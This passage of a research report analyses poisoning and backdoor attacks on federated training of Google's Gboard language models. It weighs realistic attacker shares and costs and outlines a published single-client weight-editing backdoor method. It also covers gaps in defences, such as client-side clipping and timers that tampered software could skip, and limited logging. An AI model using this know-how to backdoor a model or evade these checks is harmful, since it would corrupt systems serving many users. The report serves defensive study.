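Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. However, Google trains a separate Gboard model for each language and country, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. They estimate that the number of phones available to train a model ranges from 0.83 million for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil.

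The table converts the attacker shares in several simulations, and the two proposed limits, into numbers of phones.

| Setting | Malicious share | Phones needed, US English (13 million) | Phones needed, Portugal (0.83 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Chen's main tests, 4 of 20 clients | 20% | 2.6 million | 166,000 |
| Dao and colleagues' benchmark, 10 of 100 | 10% | 1.3 million | 83,000 |
| Smallest A3FL attack, 1 of 100 | 1% | 130,000 | 8,300 |
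| Proposed limit for data poisoning | 0.1% | 13,000 | 830 |
| Proposed limit for model poisoning | 0.01% | 1,300 | 83 |

The simulated shares are 10 to 200 times the limit for data poisoning and 100 to 2,000 times the limit for model poisoning. But at $25 each, 83 phones would cost about $2,100, and 8,300 phones about $208,000. For a model with a small population, the price of the phones would not keep a determined attacker below a 0.01% share. Getting rooted phones past the operator's security checks may be the bigger obstacle.

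### Experiments with realistic attacker shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three tasks: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. Data poisoners trained on mislabelled examples, while model poisoners sent updates designed to increase the model's error. Under plain averaging, clean accuracy was:

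| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. For FEMNIST, its results section instead reports losses of about 5 percentage points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is hard to interpret, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

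Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. But they also call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system, and two of the losses in the table are larger than that.

Their measure of accuracy also favours the defender, because they report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, even if an attack ruined it later. Under plain averaging, the model poisoner could multiply a harmful update by up to 10^20, so selecting one malicious client once was enough to wreck the model. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 selected per round, a malicious client would first be selected after about 200 rounds on average. The model could learn a good deal by then, but the operator would benefit only by keeping a copy from before the attack.

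The results for norm bounding (also called norm clipping) are stronger evidence of safety. At the proposed limits, none of the attacks lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any dataset. In a longer test, 0.1% of clients carried out model poisoning for 5,000 rounds, and accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than 5 points. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy in that test, but they need more computation, which matters when a round may include thousands of clients.

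Some defences reduced accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 47% with Krum and 64% with CRFL, compared with 87% with both plain averaging and norm bounding.

Data poisoners in the main tests held 20,000 to 50,000 examples each, while honest clients had about 20 to 50 on average in the image tasks. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend capping how much data each client can contribute. A cap would probably be less effective against backdoors, which can need very few examples. The attacker in Wang and colleagues' study used 166 images to backdoor a digit classifier, in a dataset where a typical writer contributed about 100.

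### Why the results may not carry over to backdoors

A backdoor attacker meets less resistance than an untargeted one because it can choose inputs that few honest clients hold, while an untargeted attacker has to outweigh honest clients on nearly every kind of input. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, writing that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, whereas untargeted label flipping has no effect even on an unprotected system. A small loss of accuracy under an untargeted attack is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor would fail.

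A low share of malicious clients offers little protection by itself if the server does not limit the length of updates. The model replacement attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked half the time on word prediction with 0.01% of clients malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues later proposed that same share as the practical limit.

Clipping prevents an attacker from replacing the global model in a single round, so the case for low practical risk depends on both attackers being rare and the clipping bound being enforced. Sun and colleagues did test backdoors under clipping, but the lowest share of malicious clients they tried was 0.33%.

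An attacker also gets more chances over time. An operator selects clients repeatedly while training one model, and may then train successive models for the same task. Xu and colleagues, for example, describe a replacement for an earlier Spanish keyboard model. An attacker who fails to backdoor one model can try again with the next, and may need only one success if the operator releases that version.

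### One malicious client on real federated software

The most direct test on practical software comes from Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*. Their attacker controls one client and combines training with weight editing:

1. It takes part honestly for some rounds and records how each weight in the global model changes.
2. It selects weights that have changed little but respond strongly to the trigger.
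3. It freezes all the other weights and trains the selected ones on clean and triggered data. A penalty keeps these weights insensitive to random noise, so that other clients' data is less likely to change them.
4. It increases the weights along the paths that connect the trigger to the target label.

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on retinal disease detection and face recognition with 10 clients, loan prediction with 51, and abusive comment detection with 100. Each round included 10 clients. When the attacker edited fewer than a fifth of the weights, the backdoor succeeded more than 88% of the time in all four tasks.

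In the round of the attack, clean accuracy fell by about 2.6% in retinal disease detection but by 21% in face recognition, where all of a person's photographs belonged to one client. An operator would probably notice the larger drop.

On the comment task, attack success rose as the server selected more clients per round, from 10 to 50, because the attacker was more likely to be among them. Success fell between 50 and 70 clients, when the attacker was already likely to be selected and extra honest updates mainly diluted the malicious one.

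Shi and colleagues then attacked the loan task on four open-source platforms: TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL. FATE and PaddleFL leave local training to the client, so the attacker replaced the training code. On the other two, where the server directs the client's training step by step, the attacker paused the upload, trained a backdoored model separately and sent that instead. The success rate was above 93% on all four platforms. The attack added less than 30 seconds, while the servers typically waited up to two minutes for a client.

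The platform tests show that the software accepted a substituted model, but not that the attack would work on a large public service, because Shi and colleagues used a research dataset with 51 clients. In a separate test on handwritten characters, an attacker with 1% of clients had almost 100% success without a defence, but needed 10% once the server clipped updates. Shi and colleagues concede that their attack may not work with millions of participants, and say that no existing method can genuinely compromise training on that scale.

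### Consortia of institutions

The argument from scale does not apply to a consortium of ten hospitals, where one dishonest member is 10% of the clients and may take part in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical there. The members are bound by contract, run professionally maintained software and risk criminal liability. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and keep control of its systems throughout training, which is harder than briefly stealing data.

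The experiments simulated 50 institutions whose customers or patients supplied poisoned data, with that data spread across all the institutions or concentrated in a few. Untargeted data poisoning had a negligible effect in both cases, even under plain averaging. The experiments did not test a dishonest institution.

In Shi and colleagues' medical experiment, one of ten participants controlled its own training and planted a backdoor. Contracts may make such an attack unlikely, but they do not make it technically difficult. How well they deter attacks also depends on tracing the backdoor to the participant responsible, which secure aggregation makes harder.

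### Clipping and noise in Google's keyboard

Google has published details of several protections in Gboard. It introduced most of them to protect users' privacy, but some also restrict backdoor attacks.

According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Google began using clipping and noise in Gboard in 2020, to stop a Spanish model memorising what individuals typed. Xu and colleagues report that by 2023 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had formal differential privacy guarantees, and that Google required such guarantees for future language models.

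In the algorithm Xu and colleagues published, each phone clips its own update before sending it, so a phone with altered software could skip the clipping. The server could clip the updates again only if it did not use secure aggregation.

The arithmetic of secure aggregation does not close this gap. It has to leave enough room for every client in a round to send the largest permitted values, so a dishonest client could use the room meant for all of them. Google trained two of the models in the study, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, with both secure aggregation and differential privacy.

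The noise is much stronger than in most backdoor experiments. For each Gboard model, the noise had a standard deviation of seven times the clipping bound, and the server added it to the sum of about 6,500 updates. One clipped malicious update would therefore be small compared with the noise on even a single weight. Many malicious updates in the same direction could still add up over the rounds.

Differential privacy also gives a formal limit on a phone's influence, but the limit weakens quickly when several phones collude. Xu and colleagues measure privacy by a number ρ, which bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models that training could produce with and without one device. For k devices, the bound rises to k²ρ. By Pinsker's inequality, the devices can change the probability of any outcome, including a working backdoor, by at most:

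√(k²ρ/2)

The US English model trained with secure aggregation had ρ = 0.25, so one device could change the probability by at most 35 percentage points, and two by at most 71. For three devices, the formula gives more than 100 points and therefore sets no limit. These are worst-case bounds, and three devices would probably achieve far less in practice. The bounds assume that the malicious devices clip their updates.

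Xu and colleagues also limit how often a phone takes part, which reduces an attacker's opportunities. The most times any device contributed ranged from two to eight, depending on the model. A timer makes each phone wait two to six days between turns, but it runs on the phone itself, so an attacker who has altered the software might be able to ignore it.

### Checking the device

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes another protection. Each phone sends an attestation token, which Google's server uses to check the client's integrity. The paper says this check is meant to protect against botnets.

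Attestation limits attackers who rescale or project their updates, edit weights, or change the training loss, because each of these requires altering the client's software or its output. It does not stop someone from feeding poisoned examples to the genuine program, for instance by repeatedly typing a chosen sentence on an unmodified phone.

The check does not prove that a phone trained honestly. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review of Google's experience, says that verifying work on client devices can be difficult. It lists full mutual verification, in which phones and servers check the integrity of each other's code, as a goal for 2025 and later.

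### Moving training into trusted hardware

The 2024 review also proposed moving the computation of updates from phones to trusted execution environments on servers. Google first used this hardware mainly for statistics. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described using it for federated training as a promising prospect, and gave discovering new words typed in Gboard as an example of existing use. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Google was training production Gboard models on this hardware.

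In that system, an attacker who compromises a phone can poison its data but cannot rescale or edit its update. The server can also clip the update, so the attacker cannot skip that step. Tuning the trigger may be harder too, because A3FL and similar attacks rely on reading the global model during training.

Daly and colleagues say that the server in the new system can use collected data on a schedule that does not depend on which phones are available. Keeping phones idle and charging all day would therefore probably do less to increase an attacker's chances of taking part.

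Trusted hardware can have flaws. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding side channels, which indirectly leak information from a protected program. Such leaks would mainly threaten users' privacy. An attacker could restore rescaling or weight editing only through a flaw that allowed changes to the computation.

| Protection | Training on triggered data | Rescaling | Weight editing |
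|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Shortens long updates but allows short ones | Limits it strongly, unless the client can skip the step | Limits large edits |
| Noise | Can hide a rare, small contribution | Little effect on a very long update without clipping | Can disturb small edits |
| Device attestation | No effect if the genuine program is running | Blocks altered software that fails the check | Blocks altered software that fails the check |
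| Training in trusted hardware | Still possible through uploaded data | Removes the client's opportunity | Removes the client's opportunity |

### Real incidents

The studies by Shejwalkar and colleagues and Shi and colleagues rely on simulations and on tests of open-source software. They do not establish whether anyone has backdoored a deployed federated system or how often people have tried.

A lack of public reports would not settle the question either, because an operator may never notice a backdoor and may keep no record of who sent which update. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google's federated learning service does not log individual updates and discards attestation tokens and network addresses before aggregation. If someone discovered a trigger in a model trained this way, Google could examine the model but would have little chance of identifying the phones that sent the malicious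 updates.
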